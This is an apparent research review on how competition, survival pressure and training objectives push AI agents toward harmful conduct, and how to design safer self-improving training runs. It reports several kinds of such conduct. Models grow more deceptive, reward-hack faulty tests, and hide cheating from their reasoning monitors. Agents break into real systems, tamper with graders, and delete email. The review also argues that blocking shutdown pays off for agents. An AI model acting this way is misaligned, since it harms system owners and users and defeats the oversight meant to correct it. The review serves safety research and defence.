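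Rewarding helpful instances in ordinary times works much better. If the reward is a fraction B of what an instance normally produces, selection makes the whole lineage helpful whenever (2s − 1)B ≥ c. When accuracy (s) is 90 per cent and the cost (c) is 10 per cent, a reward of 12.5 per cent is enough. At 60 per cent accuracy and the same cost, the reward must be at least 50 per cent. If people are no better than chance at recognising help, no reward is large enough.

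Lo and Zhao also show how such an arrangement could break down. Judging AI systems takes effort but benefits everyone, so people have a reason to leave it to others, as herders do with keeping watch. A lineage could also put resources into its own ability to recover. Penalties for unhelpful behaviour work only within a range, because weak ones don't deter it and very strong ones give systems more reason to evade detection or merely appear to comply. Even when selection favours some helpful behaviour, there may not be enough of it for people to survive alongside a growing AI population.

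These results depend on the model's assumptions, and nobody has measured p, c or s for real AI systems. The model also divides all behaviour into helping people and self-directed copying, though a company's AI might do both in the same task. But it makes the dispute between Hendrycks and Boudry more precise. In the model, human control over reproduction makes AI helpful only if people can tell which systems helped them and those systems still need their support.

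### Competing for an audience

Competition for customers or votes could give a system a reason to mislead people even if its survival is never at stake. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested this with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for candidates and social media posts about news stories. Training on sales pitches went as follows:

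1. The model read a real product description and wrote two pitches, reasoning before each.
2. Twenty simulated customers, played by another language model with different personalities, commented on the pitches and chose one.
3. The researchers trained the model on the pitch that most customers preferred and discarded the other.
4. In a version called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments.

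The researchers then compared each trained model with its original version on new products, candidates and stories. Another model, GPT-4o, checked the messages against the source material. The table gives the results for text feedback, in per cent:

| Task and model | Win rate against the original model | False or misleading messages before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5 | 0.91 | 1.27 |
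| Sales, Llama | 55.9 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0 | 5.70 | 7.23 |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5 | 1.66 | 4.79 |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4 | 7.78 | 5.53 |

In one case, the trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, although the description didn't mention the material. In another, it reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the article said at least 78. Both models also used more populist language in the campaign statements and encouraged harmful behaviour more in the posts. They did all of this despite instructions to stay truthful.

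The effects are smaller than the most-quoted figures suggest. Disinformation in Qwen's posts rose by 188.6 per cent, but from a base of fewer than 2 posts in 100. The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two numbers come from different training methods. Dishonesty and success also did not always rise together. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but won hardly any more customers, and Llama's posts became more popular and more accurate.

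The experiment also doesn't isolate competition. During training, both pitches came from the same model, so no rival gained when one of them lost. This is much like ordinary preference training, with simulated customers as the evaluators. The customers saw only the pitches, so they couldn't know that the silicone was invented. One useful control would also give them the product description, and another would have them rate one pitch at a time. If the false claims disappeared only when customers had the description, the cause would be their inability to check facts rather than the contest between pitches. Rivalry would still matter outside the laboratory, because it gives companies a reason to train models this way.

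Contests can encourage other kinds of cheating. According to Frontier's *AI Is Starting to Build Its Successor. Who Gets to Say Wait?* (2026), when Google DeepMind put a hundred agents into a simulated mathematics conference, one found a way to get credit for empty proofs, and some of the rest copied it and some reported it.

### Survival pressure in a prompt

Several researchers have placed finished language models in simulated worlds where they can starve or kill one another. In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, 16 agents, all run by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, moved around a grid looking for food. Each turn cost an agent a fixed amount of food, and it died if it ran out. The agents could gather, trade, rest, train or attack, and the prompt gave them no advice about which to do. In a separate mating version, half of the agents could propose reproduction and the other half could accept or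 refuse. The results were:

| Version | Food cost per turn | Attacks | Trades | Alive at the end | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival, two runs | 2 | 76 and 85 | 11 and 12 | 3 and 4 | 60 |
| Survival | 4 | 63 | 12 | 2 | 60 |
| Survival | 5 | 61 | 29 | 2 | 60 |
| Survival | 6 | 39 | 16 | 1 | 58 |
| Survival | 7 | 19 | 8 | 1 | 20 |
| Mating | 2 | 0 | 6 | 12 | 40 |

The mating version had no attacks, but this is weak evidence that survival pressure causes aggression, because that version ran only once, on a smaller grid, for fewer turns and with different actions available. Seven of its 19 agents, counting offspring, also died, although it was designed to let everyone survive. The survival runs don't show that more pressure leads to more aggression. Attacks made up about 12 or 13 per cent of all actions when agents used 2 food per turn, and about 9 per cent when they used 7. The number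 of attacks was also lower at 7, mainly because the agents died sooner.

The choice of model or world may matter more than the pressure. The paper cites an earlier study in which GPT-4o and Gemini attacked in more than 80 per cent of cases when resources were scarce. In Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* (2026), the company Emergence describes agents that turned to crime in a virtual world that ran for weeks. Emergence attributes the crime to the time the agents had to develop distinct personalities.

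None of the agents in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* changed through selection. The pressure came from the prompt, which listed how much food each agent had left. When an agent died, the next game started with the same model, its weights unchanged. So the experiment shows how the model had already learned to act when food is short, probably from stories, histories and games in its training data, in which hungry characters often fight. It can't show what survival pressure does to goals. To test that, researchers would have to copy the surviving agents' weights or instructions into the next generation, with small changes, and see whether later generations behaved differently in a world with plenty of food.

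The results still matter for safety, because someone could put a deployed agent in a similar situation by telling it that it will be shut down if it performs poorly. An agent that has never faced selection for survival could then act as if it had.

### How training to serve people goes wrong

Service objectives don't reward a system for surviving or for beating others. But training can reward only what evaluators or programs measure, and that is never exactly what people want. Once a measure becomes a target, it stops being a reliable guide to the thing it measured, which economists call Goodhart's law. In Heylighen's example, scientists who are judged by how many papers they publish respond by publishing more papers of lower quality.

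Flattery is the simplest case. People tend to like answers that agree with them, so preference training can teach a model to agree even when the person is wrong. The training goal described earlier, which rewards high scores but penalises drifting from the original model, can turn a mild preference into a strong habit. Fully optimising this goal multiplies the original odds of one response over another by e^(Δ/β), where Δ is the difference between their scores and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model flatters one time in five before this training, evaluators score flattery 0.2 points higher than honesty, and β is 0.1. The odds of flattery rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4, and the model then flatters about 65 per cent of the time.

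Checkable tasks avoid this problem but have another, reward hacking, in which a system passes the check without doing the job. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave coding agents problems that each included a faulty test, which correct code failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. Only 7 per cent of agents cheated when they worked alone.

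In teams that shared a record of everyone's work, 33 per cent of agents cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything to copy. Vaid traced most of this to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 single agents given the sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents not given it. The agents had no rivals and faced no threat to their survival, but telling them how their work would be judged was enough to make many of them try to pass the tests instead of doing the task.

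After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, most models cheated far more often, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid thinks differences in alignment training may partly explain the variation, and cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than its OpenAI counterpart. Reward hacking is therefore not an inevitable result of training on tasks, although no company has reliably eliminated it.

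Penalties can make cheating harder to detect. In a 2025 experiment cited by Vaid and by Lo and Zhao, researchers penalised a model when its written reasoning revealed that it was cheating. Under strong training pressure, the model kept cheating but stopped writing about it. Breeders who remove only the cheats they notice could also make cheating harder to detect.

A system can also pursue a legitimate task recklessly. In September 2026, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* found that Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during security tests, ignoring signs that the targets were real. Scientific American reports that agents from several developers have taken unauthorised routes when those seemed useful. Marius Hobbhahn, who studies such behaviour, told the magazine that laboratories have enormous financial reasons to prevent it but still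 haven't managed to.

An agent can behave this way without wanting power. If it has a 60 per cent chance of finishing a task by permitted means and a 90 per cent chance by breaking into another system, a reward based only on finishing favours the break-in, whatever the harm to that system's owner. Unlike the selfishness Hendrycks describes, the break-in gains the agent nothing that lasts beyond the task, but it may harm the owner just as much.

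### Self-preservation as a means

A system may protect itself even if neither selection nor training ever rewarded it for surviving, because staying active helps with almost any goal. Boudry quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell on this point: "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." Steve Omohundro made a similar argument in 2008. Gathering resources and gaining influence also help with almost any goal, so systems with very different goals may pursue all three as means. Researchers call this instrumental convergence.

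Suppose an agent gets a payoff of 1 for finishing a task, but there is a probability q that someone will switch it off first. The agent can block the switch, which reduces its payoff by k. Its expected payoff is 1 − q if it leaves the switch alone and 1 − k if it blocks it, so blocking is better whenever k is less than q. This comparison doesn't depend on what the task is, so the result is the same for making coffee and proving theorems.

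Longer tasks give an agent more reason to prevent itself from being switched off. If the chance of being switched off is one in a thousand at each step, the chance over T steps is 1 − 0.999ᵀ, which is about 1 per cent for ten steps and 63 per cent for a thousand. An agent that could block the switch by giving up 5 per cent of its reward would do so only in the longer task. As companies give agents longer tasks, this incentive grows even if the agents' goals stay the same.

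Boudry considers this argument weak and says that a desire to survive or dominate has to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection. Heylighen rejects it because the real world has too many possible outcomes for any machine to calculate which action best serves its goal, so the perfect maximiser that the argument seems to assume can't exist. This is a fair objection to stories about a machine that turns the universe into paperclips, but an agent, like a person protecting themselves, doesn't need to evaluate every possible future to recognise that it can't finish a task after someone switches it off.

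The argument shows that a narrowly specified goal gives an agent a reason to avoid being switched off, but it doesn't show that every capable system will do so. An agent that also cares about obeying the switch, or that treats being switched off as evidence that it has misunderstood the task, would weigh shutdown differently. The break-ins fit the argument's general pattern, since the agents used forbidden means to complete ordinary tasks, but they aren't evidence that the agents were protecting themselves.

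Self-preservation that serves another goal is also more limited than self-preservation that evolves. An agent that stays active only to finish a report has no reason to do so once the report is done, and it should accept a replacement that can finish the report better. A lineage selected for survival has no such stopping point, because selection rewarded persistence itself. Applying survival selection to capable agents could therefore turn self-preservation from a temporary means into a permanent goal.

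### Cooperation against outsiders

Agents rewarded for cooperating can still harm people outside their group, because the shared reward in a common-payoff game may leave out effects on those people. Suppose two AI programmers and an AI reviewer each earn 1 point when a company accepts their code, but a hidden fault in the code would lose the company 10 points. The team gets 3 points if the reviewer approves the faulty code and nothing if it rejects it. The better the three agents are at acting in their common interest, the more likely the company is to end up with the faulty code.

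Agents may start cheating without a secret agreement if each notices what the others do and what the system rewards. In Vaid's teams, 94 per cent of the agents that saw an accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

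An outside AI reviewer with no stake in the team's success approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but cheating still spread. After seeing a teammate's cheat, nearly always one marked as rejected, 59 of 172 agents cheated too. Warnings from honest teammates worked better. After seeing one cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody warned them, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two. But if the cheat was already marked as accepted in the record, 82 per cent still cheated after a warning.

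Vaid's results show imitation rather than full collusion, since the agents didn't conspire to deceive anyone. Lo and Zhao describe a case that comes closer. During a test of about 1,200 agents at OpenAI in 2026, much of the agents' activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 of them helped break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The grader and Hugging Face were both outside the group, and the agents' reward didn't account for harm to either.

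Competition between agents can work against collusion of this kind. In a zero-sum game, no agreement between the two players can make both better off. If a reviewer gained a point and the programmers lost one for every real fault it found, it would have no reason to cover for them. It would, however, gain by inventing faults, unless somebody checked its accusations. The protection against collusion disappears if the players can get something from outside the game, for example by tampering with the grader so that it gives both full marks.

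## Choosing the pressures in a training run

A company that wants a coding agent to keep improving has to choose a filter, a problem source, and what happens to versions that do badly. Imagine that it starts with a deliberately harsh design. Twenty agents each consist of a language model and a program that gives the model its tools, and each agent can edit its own program. A round goes as follows:

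1. A proposer plants bugs in some software and earns 1 − s for each, where s is the solve rate.
2. The agents try to repair the bugs, and the system ranks them by how many they repair.
3. Each agent receives computing time according to its rank and has to spend some of it on copying itself.
4. The system deletes any agent that runs out of computing time.

This would probably work for a while, because agents that repaired more bugs would leave more copies. But an agent could also leave more copies by hoarding computing time, spoiling its rivals' repairs or tampering with the ranking. The company can remove these incentives by replacing one part at a time:

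| Change | What it may cost | Risk it reduces | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score agents separately and let the system do the copying | Some variety in how agents reach a solution | Self-preservation, hoarding and sabotage | Fair for capability, from a controlled test on 32-byte programs; little for the goals of language-model agents |
| Keep old versions in an archive | Storage, and attempts spent on weak versions | Losing a good version, or being unable to undo a harmful change | Fair: large gains but few repeated runs |
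| Reward the proposer for what the solver learns | Much more computing time per problem | Impossible or pointless problems | Fair for small models and short runs |
| Admit only problems that pass strict checks | Some useful problems, and eventually most new ones | Training on wrong answers | Strong for small models on programming tasks |
| Tie problems to tasks that people want done | Discoveries nobody thought to ask for, and people's time | Drift into useless or harmful skills | Fair in mathematics, thin elsewhere |

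### Ranking without a stake in survival

The scoring rule affects whether an agent gains from sabotage. If an agent's score is its own repairs minus a rival's, spoiling one of the rival's repairs raises its score as much as making one more of its own. If the score counts only the agent's own repairs, sabotage does not raise it.

Separate scores don't remove all competition, because the system still has to choose which versions to build on. An agent that lowered another's score would improve its own chance of being chosen. The company should therefore test agents in isolation, give each one the same computing time regardless of its earlier scores, and shut it down when the task ends. The system then ranks solutions, but an agent can gain computing time or copies of itself only by doing the task.

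Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, think that selecting agents on relative performance could favour aggression, deception and spite, but say nobody has properly tested whether it does so more than absolute scoring. One experiment they describe suggests that the starting model matters too. Language-model agents played a cooperation game over several generations, and later agents could inherit successful strategies. Claude populations cooperated about 80 to 90 per cent of the time throughout, GPT-4 populations started at around 70 per cent and declined, and Gemini populations were often below 60 per cent.

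The agents must also be unable to change how the system selects them. Zhang and colleagues kept the archive and the choice of parents outside the code that the Darwin Gödel Machine could edit. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) argues that agents explore less if they can't rewrite their own improvement process. A reasonable compromise is to let agents change how they come up with improvements, but not the tests or the rule for choosing parents. An agent that could edit that rule could become a parent more often without getting better at coding.

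### An archive with a quarantine

An archive helps safety as well as capability, because it records which change led to which behaviour and lets developers go back to an earlier version. But it also preserves harmful versions. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, every agent in the archive that hasn't solved the whole benchmark keeps some chance of becoming a parent. If an unsafe agent had a 1 per cent chance in each round, it would have about a 55 per cent chance (1 − 0.99⁸⁰) of becoming a parent at least once in 80 rounds.

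The company should therefore set that chance to zero for any version that fails a safety test, and keep the version only for study. This is a minimal criterion that includes safety. The company could lose some capability this way, since an unsafe version may contain a useful tool, but engineers can copy the tool into a safer version.

### Planting bugs worth repairing

*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a real system much like the proposer and solver in this example. A single model plants bugs in real software and learns to repair them. The proposer's reward is −1 for a bug that fails the system's checks, −0.8 for a valid bug that the solver always or never repairs, and 1 − 1.8s for any other, where s is the fraction of the solver's attempts that succeed.

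For valid bugs, this is Absolute Zero's reward multiplied by 1.8 and then reduced by 0.8, so it ranks them in the same order and still gives the most to bugs that the solver rarely repairs. If a bug changes an arbitrary number that the solver can only guess, and one guess in eight is right, the proposer earns 0.775. A mistake in handling leap years that the solver repairs half the time earns only 0.1, although the solver could learn something from it that it can use in other programs.

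A reward for measured improvement, like SOAR's, could distinguish these bugs, but calculating it for every bug would take far too much compute. The company could use the solve rate to discard bugs that are trivial or impossible and measure improvement only for whole batches.

The checks matter as much as the reward. Wei and colleagues' system accepts a bug only if it makes previously passing tests fail. Undoing the proposer's change to any one file must also fix at least one failing test, which excludes irrelevant edits. Before grading a repair, the system restores the original test files, so the solver can't pass by rewriting them. It also deletes the project's history so the solver can't look up the original code there. These defences are good but block only the kinds of cheating that someone has thought of.

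Valid bugs can still be poor exercises. When Wei and colleagues told the proposer only to create bugs, it settled on superficial one-line changes, and the solver learned little. Telling the proposer to remove larger pieces of code or reverse past changes to the project worked better. They also turned failed repairs into new problems, which gave the solver bugs to fix that were more like those programmers make.

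None of this ensures that the proposer's bugs resemble those that trouble users. The company could collect real bug reports, show the proposer some that the agent can't yet fix, and keep the rest for testing. Hughes and colleagues warn that without this kind of guidance, an open-ended system could end up producing obscure theorems or useless proteins. The company could still reserve a small share of attempts for exploration, to reduce the chance of missing something nobody had asked for.

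### Where opposition still helps

An opponent is useful for finding the worst thing a system might do. If a fault appears on one input in a million, a thousand random tests have about a 0.1 per cent chance of finding it. An opponent that learns from its failures can search where faults are likely.

*TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used this idea to make language models safer. It trained three copies of the same model in turn. An attacker rewrites harmful requests to get past a defender's safeguards, and an evaluator judges the defender's answers. The defender gets a reward of −1 for an unsafe answer, 0 for a bare refusal and 1 for an answer that is both safe and helpful, so it can't do well by refusing everything. The attacker gets more reward when it succeeds against several different models, and loses some for repeating earlier attacks.

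After ten rounds, the success rate of attacks on the 14-billion-parameter defender had fallen from 13.9 to 4.4 per cent on one safety benchmark, and from 31.5 to 4.6 per cent on another. This safety training barely changed the models' average scores on four benchmarks of reasoning and instruction-following, which moved by −0.5 points for the 4-billion-parameter model, +1.2 for the 8-billion one and −0.1 for the 14-billion one.

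An attacker trained alone, with no penalty for repetition, settled on a few fixed templates. It succeeded in 98.2 per cent of attempts against a weak model but only 0.2 per cent against a stronger one. An attacker trained in the full system succeeded in 85.4 per cent of attempts against the weak model and 6.6 per cent against the stronger one. Training alongside a changing defender did more to keep the attacks varied than the penalty did. But Tan and colleagues did not train a defender on a fixed collection of equally varied attacks, so they can't tell how much of the defender's improvement came from facing a live attacker.

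In the coding example, an attacker model could look for repairs that pass the tests but break on other inputs or expose private data. It should earn a reward only when it supplies an input that reproduces the fault, because otherwise it could be rewarded for reporting faults that don't exist. It should also be a separate model that the company never releases, because Tan and colleagues expect that training a model to attack would weaken its safeguards.

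### Control and creativity

*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) explains why open-ended systems are hard to control by separating what the designer wants, what the search rewards, and what the resulting agents pursue. Here, the company wants useful and safe software, the search rewards passing tests, and an agent might learn to satisfy whatever grades it. The gap between what the designer wants and what the search rewards tends to be wider in open-ended search than in ordinary training, because the reward is often only a guess about what will lead to good results. Agents can also pursue something other than what the search rewards. For example, evolution rewarded survival and reproduction but produced people who use birth control.

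Ecoffet and colleagues don't think such departures are always bad, because much of what people value, such as art and justice, came from pursuing something other than reproduction. They therefore see a conflict with the usual aim of AI safety, which is to tie a system closely to a chosen objective. Their point about evolution is fair, but it gives the company little reason to welcome unplanned goals, since nothing ensures that people will approve of them.

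Ecoffet and colleagues give mixed evidence on whether people can steer open-ended processes. Breeders produced tame foxes in about 30 generations. But an attempt to breed bees that made more honey led to "killer bees", and cane toads released in Australia to control a pest failed to control it and did great damage. The paper makes few firm recommendations. One test it proposes is to look for as many new robot behaviours as possible without ever trying one that crashes into a wall. The coding agent also needs to avoid some changes without trying them, because even testing them would be dangerous.

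Hughes and colleagues argue that safety and open-endedness belong together. By their definition, a system is no longer open-ended for people who can't learn from what it produces, so they treat human understanding and guidance as minimum requirements. This is a helpful design goal, but a coding agent could stop being open-ended in this sense and still become more capable, which is when its developers would most need to understand it.

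Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* that safety tests can go out of date. A developer may correctly judge that the next version's expected harm is below an acceptable limit, but a later version may exceed that limit. They cite reports about OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own accounts. In one case, it began deleting a user's email after it lost an instruction to ask first because its working memory was full. In another, it scheduled a nightly job that added instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the resulting change in behaviour for two weeks.

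For such systems, they suggest limiting how much each version can differ from the last and using lightweight monitors to pass suspicious cases to more careful reviewers. For the coding agent, this could mean allowing changes to a file-search tool automatically but having a person review changes to the agent's memory or permissions first.

### Whether careful developers fall behind

A developer that gives up competitive training may lose to one that doesn't, and Wei and colleagues' results make this a serious objection. Their self-play raised a model's score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked version of SWE-bench, and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. Throughout training, the self-play model outperformed one that used the same software projects and settings but learned from bug descriptions and tests that people had written or selected.

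That is a good reason to keep a proposer, though the proposer may not need to be adversarial. Self-play also did better than training only on bugs saved from earlier rounds, which suggests that fresh problems mattered. Wei and colleagues did not test a proposer rewarded for the solver's improvement, so they can't show that opposition produced the gain.

Several of the safer choices have increased capability where researchers tested them, though only in small models or small experiments. These include letting the system do the copying, keeping an archive, gating the problems, and steering the proposer with unsolved targets and a guide, as Bailey and colleagues did.

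Sheth and colleagues seem to disagree, since they claim that improving any two of speed, novelty and safety must make the third worse. This may be true of a system that is already as good as possible on all three, but a badly designed system can improve on two without getting worse on the third. For example, if a proposer fills the training pool with faulty programs, a strict gate can make the system learn faster and behave more predictably.

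Other precautions do take up computing time or delay release. If safety tests and reviews use 10 per cent of the computing time, the remaining 90 per cent has to be about 1.11 times as productive to compensate. Better training problems might achieve that, but they can't shorten a month's wait for outside reviewers. Sheth and colleagues reply that early precautions prevent failures that would lead to heavier regulation later. That may be right for the industry as a whole, but a single company could still lose customers in the meantime. So the careful design is probably competitive in training, but delays before release are easier to sustain if rivals accept them too.

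### What to measure during the run

Removing rivals doesn't make a self-improving agent safe. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) trained models with Absolute Zero's method for 200 steps and tested their safety every ten steps. The share of safe responses fell steadily. In another experiment, a coding agent based on a 480-billion-parameter model recorded strategies from its earlier work on SWE-bench. After three rounds, it refused only 54.4 per cent of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4 per cent. Its weights hadn't changed, and it faced neither rivals nor the threat of deletion.

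Shao and colleagues did not compare Absolute Zero with the same amount of training on problems that people wrote, so the decline may be a general effect of narrow training. A developer needs to detect it in either case. The most useful measurements would be:

- Refusals and harmful actions, on a fixed set of requests every few rounds. The tests should cover the whole agent, including its memory and tools.
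- Scores on each kind of task separately. An average can hide a collapse like the one Pu and colleagues saw when their gate let in 40 per cent of faulty programs. Their average over several kinds of task was still slightly above its starting level.
- The gap between the training reward and the results of a check that the agent can't see or change.
- Performance on real tasks that the system never uses for selection. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent from SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, compared with 14.2 for the starting agent, which is good evidence that it had gained a more general skill.
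- Behaviour in traps, such as a task with a faulty test, an unprotected scoreboard, or a chance to copy itself or block a shutdown.
- The variety of the proposer's problems and the share that pass the gate.
- Differences between forked runs. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest copying a system partway through and continuing each copy with different random choices. If one copy stays safe and another doesn't, a single successful run is weak evidence about the next.

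The number of tests matters because dangerous behaviour may be rare. If an agent misbehaves in 1 per cent of traps, 100 independent trials would miss it 37 per cent of the time, and 300 would miss it about 5 per cent. The company should also not use some of the traps when choosing parents, because selecting on every trap could breed agents that recognise traps instead of agents that behave well.

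Developers should decide before a training run which results will stop it, because a limit chosen afterwards would be easy to relax for an agent that had just set a record. For example, if refusals of harmful requests fall by more than five percentage points, the system could pause, return to the last version that passed, and wait for someone to find the change that caused the drop.
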